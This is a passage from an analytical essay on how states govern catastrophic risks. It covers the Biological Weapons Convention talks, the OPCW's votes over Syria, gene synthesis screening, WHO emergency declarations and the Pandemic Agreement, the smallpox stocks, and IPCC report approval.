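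Several delegations wanted to continue without the United States, but the group worked by consensus, so it stopped, as the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) recounts. That December the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the review conference adjourned for a year to avoid complete failure. Nobody has formally revoked the mandate. When the parties created a new group in 2022, they recorded that it did not "supersede, supplant or change" the old one, in a decision that the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) quotes.

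### Whether inspectors could catch a cheat

In 2001, negotiators disagreed on the technical question of whether anyone can verify a ban on biological weapons when much of the biology is dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and hostile applications. IAEA inspectors can account for plutonium because it does not multiply, but a vial of bacteria can grow into a large stock within weeks, so an inspector learns little from finding that nothing is missing.

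A plant's equipment also reveals little about its purpose. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the Pentagon had built a small germ plant in the Nevada desert from ordinary commercial parts, to learn whether someone could do so unnoticed. The plant made only harmless bacteria, but one built to make weapons could have looked much the same.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Iraq. UN inspectors discovered that it had imported nearly 40 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had run an offensive programme. However, these inspectors had powers that a defeated government could not easily resist, and they still took four years. Their success shows that determined inspectors can expose a large state programme. It is much weaker evidence that the short, negotiated visits in the draft protocol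 would work, and it is barely relevant to finding a small hidden laboratory.

The two sides also judged the protocol by different standards. American officials asked whether it would detect a determined violator and concluded that it would not. Its supporters compared it with having no inspections at all, and argued that declarations and visits would force a violator to hide more and take more risks. Both could be right, so a government's choice depends on whether it thinks weak verification is better than none or fears that wrongly clearing a guilty state would do more harm than having no inspections.

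The political dispute was about who would bear the burden and who would gain. The United States had the most to declare because it had the largest biodefence programme and biotechnology industry, and it doubted that it would learn much about Iran or Iraq from the visits. Developing countries wanted easier access to equipment and expertise in return for opening their laboratories. Advances in microbiology could not have resolved either complaint. VEREX had reached consensus because it could leave such matters out, but governments had to address them as soon as they began to negotiate obligations.

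### The chemical weapons agency and its votes

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also relies on a general purpose criterion, and many of the chemicals it covers have ordinary industrial uses. Yet its parties created a specialist agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague.

| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty in force | 1975 | 1997 |
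| Permanent staff | 4 | About 500 |
| Annual budget | About $1.4 million in the late 2010s | More than €70 million |
| Inspections | None | Declared weapons sites and chemical plants, plus challenge inspections on request |
| Standing scientific advice | None | A Scientific Advisory Board of 25 experts |
| If consensus fails | In practice, no decision | Two-thirds of those voting can decide matters of substance |

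By July 2023, members had destroyed all the chemical agents they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes, and OPCW inspectors had verified the destruction. The agency explains only part of the difference between the chemical and biological weapons treaties. Chemical stockpiles are bulky and easier to measure, and the chemical industry helped to design inspections it could accept. States also created the OPCW because they already agreed on far more about chemical weapons than about biological ones.

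The agency's voting rule mattered most in a dispute over Syria. In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW to identify who had used chemical weapons there. The investigation blamed several attacks on the Syrian government, Russia's ally, and others on Islamic State. Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigation's mandate, which ran out in November 2017. After that, OPCW investigators could still establish that someone had used a chemical weapon, but had no mandate to identify the attacker.

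Britain then asked for a special session of the OPCW's conference of all members, which needed the support of a third of them. The conference must first seek consensus, and if that fails, its chair defers the vote for 24 hours and tries again to reach agreement. In June 2018 members voted 82 to 24 to have the agency's staff identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. Russia and Iran voted against, arguing that only the Security Council could assign blame. The team set up to do this work issued its first report in April 2020, which attributed three attacks in 2017 to the Syrian air force. A year later members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights.

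Before 2018 the OPCW had taken nearly all its decisions by consensus. Afterwards its members voted on the budget, and its review conferences in 2018 and 2023 both ended without an agreed text. Voting was not the only reason for the split, since by June 2018 Britain had also accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Although the members lost much of their political unity, they could still write a technical norm together. In November 2019 the members, including Russia, agreed by consensus to add the family of nerve agents used in Salisbury to the convention's list of the most tightly controlled chemicals. A consensus rule would have kept the members looking united, but it would have prevented the OPCW from officially naming who was responsible for the attacks in Syria.

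### One package for science, cooperation and compliance

For two decades after 2001, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention kept negotiations on verification off the agenda and mostly held discussions. Their 2022 review conference set up a Working Group to address seven subjects, including verification, in 60 days of meetings over four years. The group must work by consensus. The conference also asked it to design two mechanisms, one for scientific advice and one for cooperation.

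The draft report of October 2025 describes how the mechanisms would work, although delegates have since revised the details. Every party could nominate one expert to a Review Group on science and technology. A Reporting Committee of up to 25, a more manageable number for writing a report, would do the more detailed work. The experts would serve as individuals and could only give advice. The Review Group would have to adopt its annual review by consensus but could record minority views in it, so a lone dissenter would have less reason to block it.

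The cooperation mechanism is based on Article X of the convention, which promises states the fullest possible exchange of biological materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. A group of 20 states would select projects for a voluntary fund, and a body open to all parties would approve the programme as a whole.

On compliance, the Working Group would recommend only that the 2027 review conference create another working group, to cover compliance and verification. Delegates broadly accept this step, but the October draft would have the new group report to the following review conference, due in 2032. The convention would therefore have no inspectors for years, even if the current Working Group succeeds.

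The BioWeapons Prevention Project reports that negotiators made the texts on the two mechanisms mirror each other because some delegations want them to have equal prominence. Every agreed paragraph also remains provisional until the whole report is agreed. Linking the issues in this way has delayed the scientific body. In August 2026 delegates settled its reporting schedule, but disputes over export licences and sanctions still prevented agreement on the report. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), published by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, found the same contrast between progress on science and deadlock over transfers.

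| Question in the 2026 talks | One position | The opposing position |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers of biological equipment and materials | Importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals | Exporting countries want to keep the final say |
| Scope of verification | The United States wants to focus on the bans on having weapons and the duty to destroy them | Others want wider coverage, and some want to include the promise of cooperation |
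| Legal force | All verification measures must be legally binding | Some non-binding measures may also be useful |
| Money for cooperation | Most speakers want to accept donors that are not parties, such as the EU | The United States objects |
| Oversight of the new bodies | The parties' annual meeting should be able to take decisions | Only the five-yearly review conference should |

The answer to the last of these questions would determine how quickly the new scientific body could take up an urgent subject. Relying on the annual meeting would also be risky. Since 2022 Russia has objected to how observers take part, so the parties have been unable to adopt rules of procedure, and the meetings have done little beyond setting the following year's dates.

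Separating the science mechanism from the rest might not speed it up, since countries that want cooperation could block it to keep their leverage. Guthrie, in BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), reports that individual delegates have begun to discuss a more drastic separation, in which some of the work would move to the Geneva Protocol. The protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so it would not require two balanced mechanisms. It would suit scientific advice on investigating alleged attacks, but it bans only use, so it would be a poor basis for checking for secret production.

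The Working Group missed its target of finishing by the end of 2025, when delegates had agreed on about half of the text. By the end of the August 2026 session, they had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent. These figures measure only the quantity of text, and the remaining disputes were the hardest. On the first day of that session, delegations refused to confirm in public some paragraphs that they had accepted in private. The chair, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, told them, "We are paid to find language that can be accepted for everybody".

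Guthrie attributes much of the delay to a few delegations, and names Iran and Russia as the two that had objected in recent sessions. The United States also held out alone on some points. Lack of expertise slowed the talks too. Before 2022, outside organisations had taught many diplomats how scientific advice works, but by February 2026 only a handful of them were still attending. The August session split into parallel small groups, which some one-person delegations could not follow. The shared expertise that helped the OSPAR officials can develop only if delegates stay long enough and have time to attend.

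The Working Group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to agree on a report for the 2027 review conference. Guterres told delegates by video that biological weapons "could unleash a catastrophe from which the world never recovers", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. He warned that AI and advances in biotechnology were making destructive biology easier to obtain, and urged delegates to reach consensus that week. Meyer had made a similar point in August, citing reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature.

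Such warnings may make it more embarrassing to block a report, but they do not address most of the remaining disputes. Governments already accept that a biological attack could be terrible. A government that fears its exports could help a weapons programme may become even less willing to give up control of export licences if it believes biology is getting more dangerous. The warnings more directly support the case for a scientific body, since a review every five years is too slow for a technology that changes every few months.

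The ban itself would survive if the talks failed, but Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process could implode and take the parties back to where they stood in 2021. Guthrie doubts that many states would then pay for another four years of talks.

### Gene synthesis standards outside the treaty

Companies and scientists have written some technical norms without waiting for the parties. Many laboratories order custom-made DNA by post, and a buyer could try to order parts of a dangerous virus. In 2009 several leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members compare orders with databases of dangerous sequences and check who their customers are. A company that runs these checks pays for them and may lose business to one that skips them, so suppliers have a commercial reason to want a common rule.

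In 2024 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, published a standard for the production of synthetic genes, ISO 20688-2, which includes requirements for screening sequences and customers. ISO seeks consensus but does not require unanimity. A draft standard normally passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. A single objector can therefore block the Working Group's report but not an ISO standard. The standard was also easier to agree on because it binds nobody unless a government, funder or customer insists on it.

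The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, launched in Geneva in 2024 with support from NTI, offers free screening software to companies that cannot afford their own. Specialists can also update software quickly. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in the journal *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that existing programs missed many of them. Before publishing, the researchers worked with the programs' makers on a fix. About 3 per cent of the designs most likely to work still escaped detection afterwards.

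A norm can become political again when governments have to endorse it. In 2021, Chinese and American academics and an international network of science academies produced the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary model for scientists' codes of conduct. The BioWeapons Prevention Project reports that in August 2026 the United States proposed deleting a sentence that mentioned them. Iran wanted to "take note" of the guidelines, while China, which had earlier preferred "endorse", said it could go no further than "acknowledge". The argument was about the guidelines' status in a diplomatic text, and scientists could keep using them whatever the outcome.

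Screening and codes of conduct mainly guard against individuals and small groups. They offer little protection against a government, which can make its own DNA or grow a natural pathogen it already holds. A standards body also cannot demand entry to a suspicious laboratory. The Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged biological attack, under powers that the General Assembly and Security Council endorsed in the 1980s, but he has no standing inspectorate and no mandate to search for weapons before they are used.

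## Pandemics: the World Health Organization's alarms and regulations

Governments deal with natural epidemics through the World Health Organization (WHO), a specialist agency of the kind that the biological weapons treaty lacks. The WHO both raises alarms and writes rules. Its Director-General can declare an international health emergency. Its member states, which meet every May as the World Health Assembly, can adopt rules that bind every member except those that opt out. The main rules, the International Health Regulations, govern how countries must monitor and report dangerous outbreaks and how they must treat travellers.

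### Who decides that there is an emergency

The Regulations once required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. In 2003 SARS, a new respiratory disease that Chinese officials had played down for months, spread to more than two dozen countries. Two years later the Assembly rewrote the Regulations to cover any dangerous event. Governments must now assess whether an outbreak is serious, is unusual, could spread abroad or could lead to limits on travel or trade. If it meets at least two of these criteria, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. The WHO can also ask a government to confirm reports from doctors or journalists.

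The Director-General decides whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern", an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. Because the definition is based on risk, a disease can meet it without having done much harm abroad.

An Emergency Committee of outside experts advises the Director-General on whether to declare an emergency. The Director-General picks its members from a roster, and they should include at least one expert nominated by the affected country. The committee hears that country's officials and meets in private. Its advice is not binding. In July 2022 the current Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency over mpox although nine committee members opposed it and six supported it.

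Bradley and Kelley observed that states never deliberately grant the informal power to draw attention to an issue. The Regulations come close to an exception, since they give one official the right to raise the alarm and no member can veto it. States could grant this right freely because the alarm obliges them to do very little. The recommendations that follow a declaration, such as those on screening travellers, are only advice. A government that closes its border against that advice must explain its decision to the WHO, which cannot make it reopen the border.

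Those border closures are also the main source of pressure against declaring an emergency. When South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, other countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. In 2014 the WHO took more than four months to declare an emergency after Guinea reported Ebola. In internal emails that the Associated Press published in 2015, senior staff worried that a declaration would anger the affected governments and damage their economies. The Director-General also needs members' votes to be re-elected and their voluntary contributions to pay for most of the WHO's work.

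The WHO also faces some pressure not to raise alarms too readily. In 2009 it declared an emergency over a new strain of influenza that turned out to be milder than it had feared, and European politicians accused it of wasting public money on vaccines.

### January 2020

Chinese authorities confirmed a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. The Emergency Committee first met on 22 January, when its members were about evenly split, and Tedros asked them to continue the next day. By then the WHO knew of 17 deaths and 584 cases, nine of them outside China, and China had just closed off Wuhan.

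On 23 January, the committee's members were still divided over whether to declare an emergency. Several thought it was too early because of the declaration's "restrictive and binary nature", according to the committee's statement, and the committee suggested that the WHO create an intermediate level of alert. Tedros did not declare an emergency, saying that the outbreak was an emergency in China but not yet a global one.

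A week later the committee met again. China now had 7,711 confirmed cases and 170 deaths, and another 83 people had fallen ill in 18 other countries. In three of those countries, people had caught the virus from each other. The committee advised declaring an emergency, and Tedros did so on 30 January. The committee also advised against restricting travel or trade, but many governments restricted travel anyway.

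The emergency committee members who wanted to wait on 23 January 2020 seem to have applied a stricter test than the one in the International Health Regulations. COVID-19 had already crossed several borders, and nobody could rule out the need for a coordinated response. The Independent Panel later concluded that the outbreak probably met the criteria by the committee's first meeting. But it also found that most governments did little in February, after the WHO had declared an emergency. Declaring it a week earlier would have saved lives only if governments had acted on the declaration, and their response in February suggests that many would not have.

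The WHO acted faster in 2026. It learned of an unidentified, highly fatal disease in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo on 5 May, and Tedros declared an emergency on 17 May. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a rarer relative of the best-known Ebola virus. According to *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease*, the Emergency Committee first met two days after the declaration, so this time it advised on how to respond to an existing emergency. *Beyond Ebola Virus in the Largest Documented Bundibugyo Virus Outbreak* lists infections in health workers and cross-border spread among the reasons for the declaration. The WHO still rated the global risk as low, so it no longer seemed to be waiting for a global threat before declaring an emergency.

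The early alarm did not contain the disease. By 17 November, the country had recorded 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Of the 720 deaths reported in the previous three weeks, 452 had happened outside treatment centres. No licensed vaccine exists for this virus. The outbreak might have been worse without the declaration, but a declaration cannot make a conflict zone safe for health workers, and the report calls insecurity the greatest obstacle to expanding the response.

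### Rules that bind unless a state objects

The WHO's constitution gives the Assembly two ways to make binding law.

| | Treaty | Regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Anything within the WHO's competence | Five listed fields, including quarantine, the naming of diseases and the labelling of medicines |
| Votes needed in the Assembly | Two-thirds | A simple majority |
| Who is bound | States that ratify | Every member that does not reject the rules by a deadline |
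| Examples | The 2003 tobacco convention; the 2025 Pandemic Agreement | The International Health Regulations |

In practice the Assembly tries to adopt regulations by consensus. In 2022 it cut the time allowed for rejecting future amendments from 18 months to ten. Four countries rejected the shorter deadline and kept the longer one. One was New Zealand, where a newly elected coalition wanted time to check the change against the national interest.

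On 1 June 2024, the Assembly adopted by consensus a larger set of amendments, which created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". This is an international emergency that is caused by a communicable disease and requires rapid and equitable international action involving the whole of government and society. It must also have spread widely within several countries, overwhelmed their health systems and caused substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so.

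The 2020 committee had wanted a lower level of alert for situations that were worrying but uncertain. Negotiators discussed an early alert but left it out. The new level is more useful for deciding when states and companies owe each other exceptional help, and the Pandemic Agreement uses it for that purpose. It does not help decide whether to sound any alarm while evidence is limited, which was the problem in January 2020.

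The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline. Its own proposals in 2022, under a different president, had helped start the process. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said that the changes could let the WHO order lockdowns and encourage censorship. The text gives little basis for the fear of lockdown orders, since it still defines the WHO's recommendations as non-binding. A better objection is that the opt-out rule can create a legal duty without a vote in a national parliament. Italy and Israel also announced rejections.

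The amendments came into force for most countries on 19 September 2025, less than 16 months after the Assembly adopted them. Because some states rejected them, two versions of the regulations are now in force. The United States went further and left the WHO in January 2026.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

COVID-19 also led governments to negotiate a new treaty. After more than three years of talks, the Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, which the WHO calls a historic moment for global public health. The day before, Slovakia had insisted on a vote in committee, and the agreement passed 124 to 0, with 11 countries abstaining, including Russia, Iran, Italy and Poland. The United States had already withdrawn from the talks.

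The agreement commits its parties to better surveillance, including of diseases that pass from animals to people, and to a shared network for distributing medical supplies. It states that the WHO gains no power to impose lockdowns or vaccine mandates. Its most specific provision would have participating manufacturers make 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic emergency, at least half of that as a donation.

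Companies would make this promise in return for access to samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. The details of the exchange, known as pathogen access and benefit-sharing, were the hardest part of the talks. Negotiators left them for a later annex "to get the deal over the line", according to BSS's *Pandemic treaty talks roll on into September* (2026). States cannot begin ratifying the agreement until the annex is complete.

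The exchange has a precedent in influenza. Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu with the WHO's laboratories around the start of 2007, after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. In 2011 the Assembly adopted a framework under which companies that receive flu samples from the WHO's network sign contracts promising benefits in return. Those contracts now cover about a tenth of future pandemic flu vaccine production.

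The same bargain may be harder to make for other diseases. Flu vaccine makers have long relied on virus samples from the network, but Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine without a sample, within days of Chinese scientists posting the virus's genetic sequence online. A country that controls the samples but not the sequences therefore has much less to bargain with. Patnaik (2026), in *Sovereign Control Over Pathogen Information*, calls control over this information the crux of the system's design.

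### The talks of 2026

States missed the May 2026 deadline for the annex, so the Assembly gave the working group another year and told it to develop legally binding contracts for companies to sign with the WHO (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). In July the group met for two weeks and considered two competing designs, a "federated" model proposed by the Africa Group and a "hybrid" one proposed by the EU.

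| Question | Africa Group and many other developing countries | EU and many other richer countries |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds samples and data? | Countries or regional centres keep them and control access | Existing laboratories and databases keep operating, under shared rules |
| When do companies take on obligations? | Before they get access | At different points, depending on who they are and what they are doing |
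| Which pathogens count? | A closed definition, so that everyone knows what they owe | An open definition that can take in new threats |
| When must a country report one? | After assessing the risk | Within 24 hours of identifying it |
| Are benefits due before a pandemic? | Yes, in smaller emergencies and early outbreaks too | Some countries want the pathogens but will not promise products at that stage |

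States disagree less about contracts than some accounts suggest. Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, reports that the EU opposes standard contracts and dislikes a "transactional approach", but Buder notes that the EU's own model includes binding contracts. The dispute is over how much the contracts should fix in advance. More than 80 states submitted ready-made contracts in December 2025. The EU and others replied that full obligations from the earliest stages of research would burden small companies and tempt firms and scientists to bypass the system.

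That risk is real, because a company can avoid a strict system by finding the same sequence in an open database. Pakistan answered that finding data somewhere is not the same as having lawful, traceable access to it, and that countries will share quickly "when they can see what comes back". Experience with COVID-19 supports Pakistan's side, since richer countries bought most of the early vaccine doses and poorer ones waited for donations. Poorer countries have good reason to want a promise before the next pandemic, while companies still need something from them.

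Delegates made some progress on the technical questions at the September session. They moved towards using both a list of known pathogens and a risk assessment for new ones, and converged on attaching permanent identifiers to samples and sequences so that others can trace their origin. But states would not say whether sharing would be a legal duty until they knew what benefits they would get, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an account for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that supports developing countries' demands. The chairs had begun to highlight areas of convergence in yellow, including words still in brackets, and some delegates no longer knew which words they had agreed on.

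OSPAR's officials could settle most of a reserve's design and refer one disputed clause to a higher level. Handing this annex to virologists would not work as well, because they could decide how to label a sample but not how many doses a country should receive for providing it. Separating access from benefits would also remove the poorer countries' leverage, which is why the Africa Group calls the two "inseparable pillars". Linking them may make a deal possible, but it also delays every technical clause until countries agree on the benefits.

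Political attention has not yet settled the terms of the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). In June the WHO published an *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026), written jointly from Geneva and Brasília, asking them to help finish the annex. The UN General Assembly made the same call in a declaration adopted in the autumn. In November the French diplomat Anne-Claire Amprou, who had co-chaired the last stage of the talks on the main agreement, returned to help lead the ninth round (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026). Tedros urged delegates to separate "what is essential and what is desirable". But the round ended on 13 November without a finished annex, and states recommitted to completing it for the World Health Assembly of May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize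 Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

Even if they succeed, the agreement needs 60 ratifications to come into force. The WHO's tobacco convention needed only 40 and came into force 21 months after its adoption. At the same pace, the Pandemic Agreement would come into force in early 2029, nine years after the COVID-19 emergency began. Until then, its uncontroversial parts, such as the supply network, are not binding treaty obligations. States can still build some of these arrangements voluntarily, and the amended Regulations already apply.

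The Regulations moved faster partly because of the opt-out rule and partly because they dealt with easier questions. Countries could create a new level of alarm without first agreeing on a company's obligations in exchange for a genetic sequence. The Assembly probably could not have put that whole exchange into regulations, because it can make them only in the five listed fields.

### The smallpox stocks

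The World Health Assembly declared the world free of smallpox in 1980, and has since had to decide whether to destroy the last known samples of the virus. Two laboratories hold them, one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and the other at Vector, a Russian research centre in Siberia. In 1996 the Assembly set 30 June 1999 as the date for destroying them. In 1999 it postponed this until 2002 at the latest to allow more research. In 2002 it postponed destruction again and has never set a new date, though it has repeatedly affirmed that the stocks should be destroyed.

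A WHO advisory committee has reviewed the research since 1999. It considers whether each proposed experiment needs live virus, and WHO teams regularly inspect both laboratories for safety. In 2013 most committee members concluded that scientists still needed live virus to develop drugs, but no longer needed it to develop vaccines or diagnostic tests.

On a favourable reading, this advice informed a political choice. The Assembly had to decide whether to keep or destroy the virus, and the experts turned that decision into specific questions about what the virus was still useful for. The research also contributed to the United States' approval of the first smallpox drug, tecovirimat, in 2018 and of a second, which works differently, in 2021. If the Assembly had insisted on destruction in 1999, researchers could not have tested either drug against the live virus.

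The less favourable reading is that the advice let governments avoid the choice. Scientists can nearly always think of another useful experiment, so asking whether research is complete favours keeping the virus. The committee can say whether a drug trial needs live virus, but it has no scientific way to decide whether a better drug is worth the risk of an accidental release. The United States and Russia wanted to keep their stocks, and in 2011 they sought a further five-year delay. Iran and others objected, and the Assembly compromised by agreeing to review the question in three years. Research gave all of them a respectable reason to postpone a confrontation that the Assembly could not win, because it cannot make either country destroy its stocks.

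The favourable reading fits the early years better, when there was no approved drug and the committee could point to a clear gap. It has become harder to defend since the second approval, because the research has met its main goals and there is still no date for destroying the stocks. However, destroying them would also achieve less than it once would have. In 2016 Canadian researchers rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000, so a government could now destroy its last vial of smallpox virus and still be able to make more. The Assembly would therefore have to decide what destruction is meant to achieve, as well as when it should happen.

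## Climate science: the IPCC and the UN climate negotiations

Governments have divided the work on climate change among three kinds of body, whereas for epidemics one agency both raises the alarm and writes the rules. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has 195 member states, assesses the science. The parties to the UN climate convention of 1992 set goals at a yearly conference known as a COP. The best-known goal, set in the Paris Agreement of 2015, is to hold warming well below 2°C and pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Two subsidiary bodies, in which the same governments sit, then turn the goals into rules. One deals with scientific and technical advice and the other with implementation.

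All three work by consensus. The convention's parties never agreed on the voting rule in their draft rules of procedure, so they have held every conference since 1995 without one.

### Why governments created their own panel

At a conference in Villach, Austria, in 1985, scientists attending in a personal capacity concluded that greenhouse gases could soon warm the world more than at any time in human history. They urged governments to consider a treaty. *Context and Early Origins of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Agrawala, 1998) describes how the conference divided the American government. The Environmental Protection Agency favoured a treaty, but the Energy Department distrusted conclusions from scientists whom no government had chosen. An assessment that governments controlled suited both agencies, because it could help prepare a treaty or delay one.

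The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. That December the General Assembly asked it to assess climate change and "realistic response strategies" (Keating 2026, *Q&A*). Under the panel's rules, its reports must be "neutral with respect to policy". Hundreds of volunteer scientists assess published research for the panel, which does no research of its own.

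In Bradley and Kelley's terms, states delegated research and advice, but they kept final approval of the summary, the part of each report that most policymakers read.

### From outline to approved summary

Each assessment cycle lasts several years and produces three main reports, which cover physical science, impacts and adaptation, and cutting emissions (mitigation). A synthesis report then combines them. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026) describes three rounds of review, after which a plenary meeting approves the summary.

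| Step | Who does the work | What governments control |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Experts draft an outline of chapters and topics | The panel must agree on the outline |
| Choosing authors | The Bureau, a group of elected climate experts, selects them | Governments elect the Bureau and nominate many of the candidates |
| First draft | Authors assess the literature, and outside experts comment | Nothing formally |
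| Second draft | Authors revise the text and draft a summary for policymakers | Governments comment alongside the experts |
| Final draft | Authors revise again | Governments comment on the summary |
| Approval | Delegates go through the summary line by line with the authors present | Every sentence needs consensus; governments accept the full report as a whole |

The IPCC's sixth assessment, completed in 2023, involved 782 authors, 66,000 articles and almost 200,000 review comments, according to *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency*, a study of how well politicians understand the IPCC's messages. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* describes the process as scientifically independent except at the final stage. This slightly overstates its independence, since governments also choose the questions at the start.

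At the approval meeting, authors can refuse any wording that their chapters do not support, so a government is unlikely to get a false claim added. However, a government that objects to an accurate sentence has a good chance of getting it removed.

In April 2014, delegates met in Berlin to approve the IPCC's summary on cutting emissions. The draft had figures that grouped countries by income and showed that upper-middle-income countries, including China, accounted for most of the recent growth in emissions. Several developing countries feared that the grouping would become a basis for new obligations. The figures were dropped from the summary but stayed in the underlying report, as Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha, who helped write it, recounted in *Political implications of data presentation* (2014). Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained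 that governments had deleted almost three-quarters of the summary's text on that subject.

Checking the evidence in advance can help a finding survive government review. In September 2013, delegates reviewed the idea of a carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given limit. *Changing climate change*, a study of how the idea entered IPCC reports, records that China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil were among its opponents. Critics objected that a figure linking temperature to carbon dioxide ignored other greenhouse gases. The scientists who wrote the IPCC chapter had heard rumours of trouble and had checked the support for each sentence beforehand. Delegates kept the carbon budget in the summary, though it was reportedly the last part they approved.

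In both cases governments were arguing about who should cut emissions, not about how bad climate change could become, so we can learn little from either about whether the IPCC plays down catastrophe.

### Whether the process plays down catastrophe

When governments approved the IPCC's summary on impacts in April 2007, Chinese and Saudi delegates objected to the authors' "very high confidence" that warming was already affecting many natural systems. The published sentence gives no confidence level. This weakened the warning, though it concerned damage that had already occurred, not the worst that might follow.

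In *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures*, Jehn and co-authors (2022) used text mining to count how often IPCC reports mention different levels of warming, and found that attention had moved towards 2°C and below. In an earlier paper, Jehn and colleagues compared such counts with the likelihood of each level, and concluded that the reports gave too little coverage to warming of 3°C or more.

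Part of the shift has an innocent explanation. Governments had adopted goals of 1.5°C and 2°C and wanted to know what these would involve, and expected warming has fallen. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from the latest climate conference, contrasts some projections of more than 4°C before the Paris Agreement with about 2.6°C if countries carry out their current plans in full. But 2.6°C is a central estimate for plans that governments may not carry out, so there is still a real chance of 3°C or more. Word counts are also a limited measure, because one careful chapter on 4°C may be worth more than a hundred passing mentions.

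*Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (Brysse, Oreskes and co-authors, 2013) suggests that scientists themselves are the main source of caution. It argues that scientists value restraint and scepticism, and fear the embarrassment of a false alarm more than an underestimate. They therefore lean towards the less dramatic conclusion when the evidence is uncertain, without any government asking them to. *A simple climate change model for the concerned public* adds that a very large assessment tends to leave out high-end estimates, because its authors avoid public disagreement that others could use as an excuse for inaction.

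The West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise the sea by several metres, and much of it rests on rock below sea level, which may make it unstable. In 2001 the IPCC projected a sea-level rise of 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100. In 2007 its main projection for the 2090s was 18 to 59 centimetres. The upper figure fell partly because the new projection left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice. Satellites had recently detected faster flow, but existing models could not reproduce it and the scientists writing the report could not agree on a number. The text explained the omission, but a reader who looked only at the table could have concluded that the danger had shrunk.

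The authors made the 2007 omission themselves, so removing line-by-line approval would not have prevented it. Governments have also approved much more alarming language since then. The 2021 summary warned that a sea level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions, because scientists do not understand the ice sheets well enough. The authors included this warning even though they could not attach a probability to it.

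The IPCC has also overstated risks. Its 2007 report on impacts falsely predicted that the Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. The prediction was in a regional chapter rather than the summary, so delegates never examined it line by line. One mistake does not refute the tendency toward understatement that Brysse and colleagues describe, but it suggests that close scrutiny of the summary catches exaggeration as well as encouraging caution.

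*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) called for the IPCC to study the worst outcomes directly. It proposed research on whether climate change could cause mass extinction or mass death, how damage in one country could set off wars or financial crises elsewhere, and how these dangers would combine. It also suggested a special IPCC report on catastrophic climate change, which could have built on an existing proposal for a report on tipping points.

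Two groups of critics replied in the same journal. In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) agreed that scientists should study such outcomes, but argued that IPCC reports already overemphasise catastrophic scenarios. They cited RCP8.5, a very high emissions scenario that many researchers now consider unlikely. In *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022) feared that the agenda could make climate change look unsolvable and lead people to give up.

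The first objection is compatible with the text-mining results. A study can use RCP8.5 to estimate wheat yields in one country without examining what happens if several large exporters lose their harvests in the same year. Researchers may therefore overuse extreme emissions scenarios while studying extreme consequences too little. Kemp and colleagues defended the subject as neglected, plausible and safe to study. The worry about hopelessness is harder to settle, but it is mainly a reason to present findings carefully. Barrett and Dannenberg's threshold model suggests that a larger expected loss can make cooperation easier to sustain.

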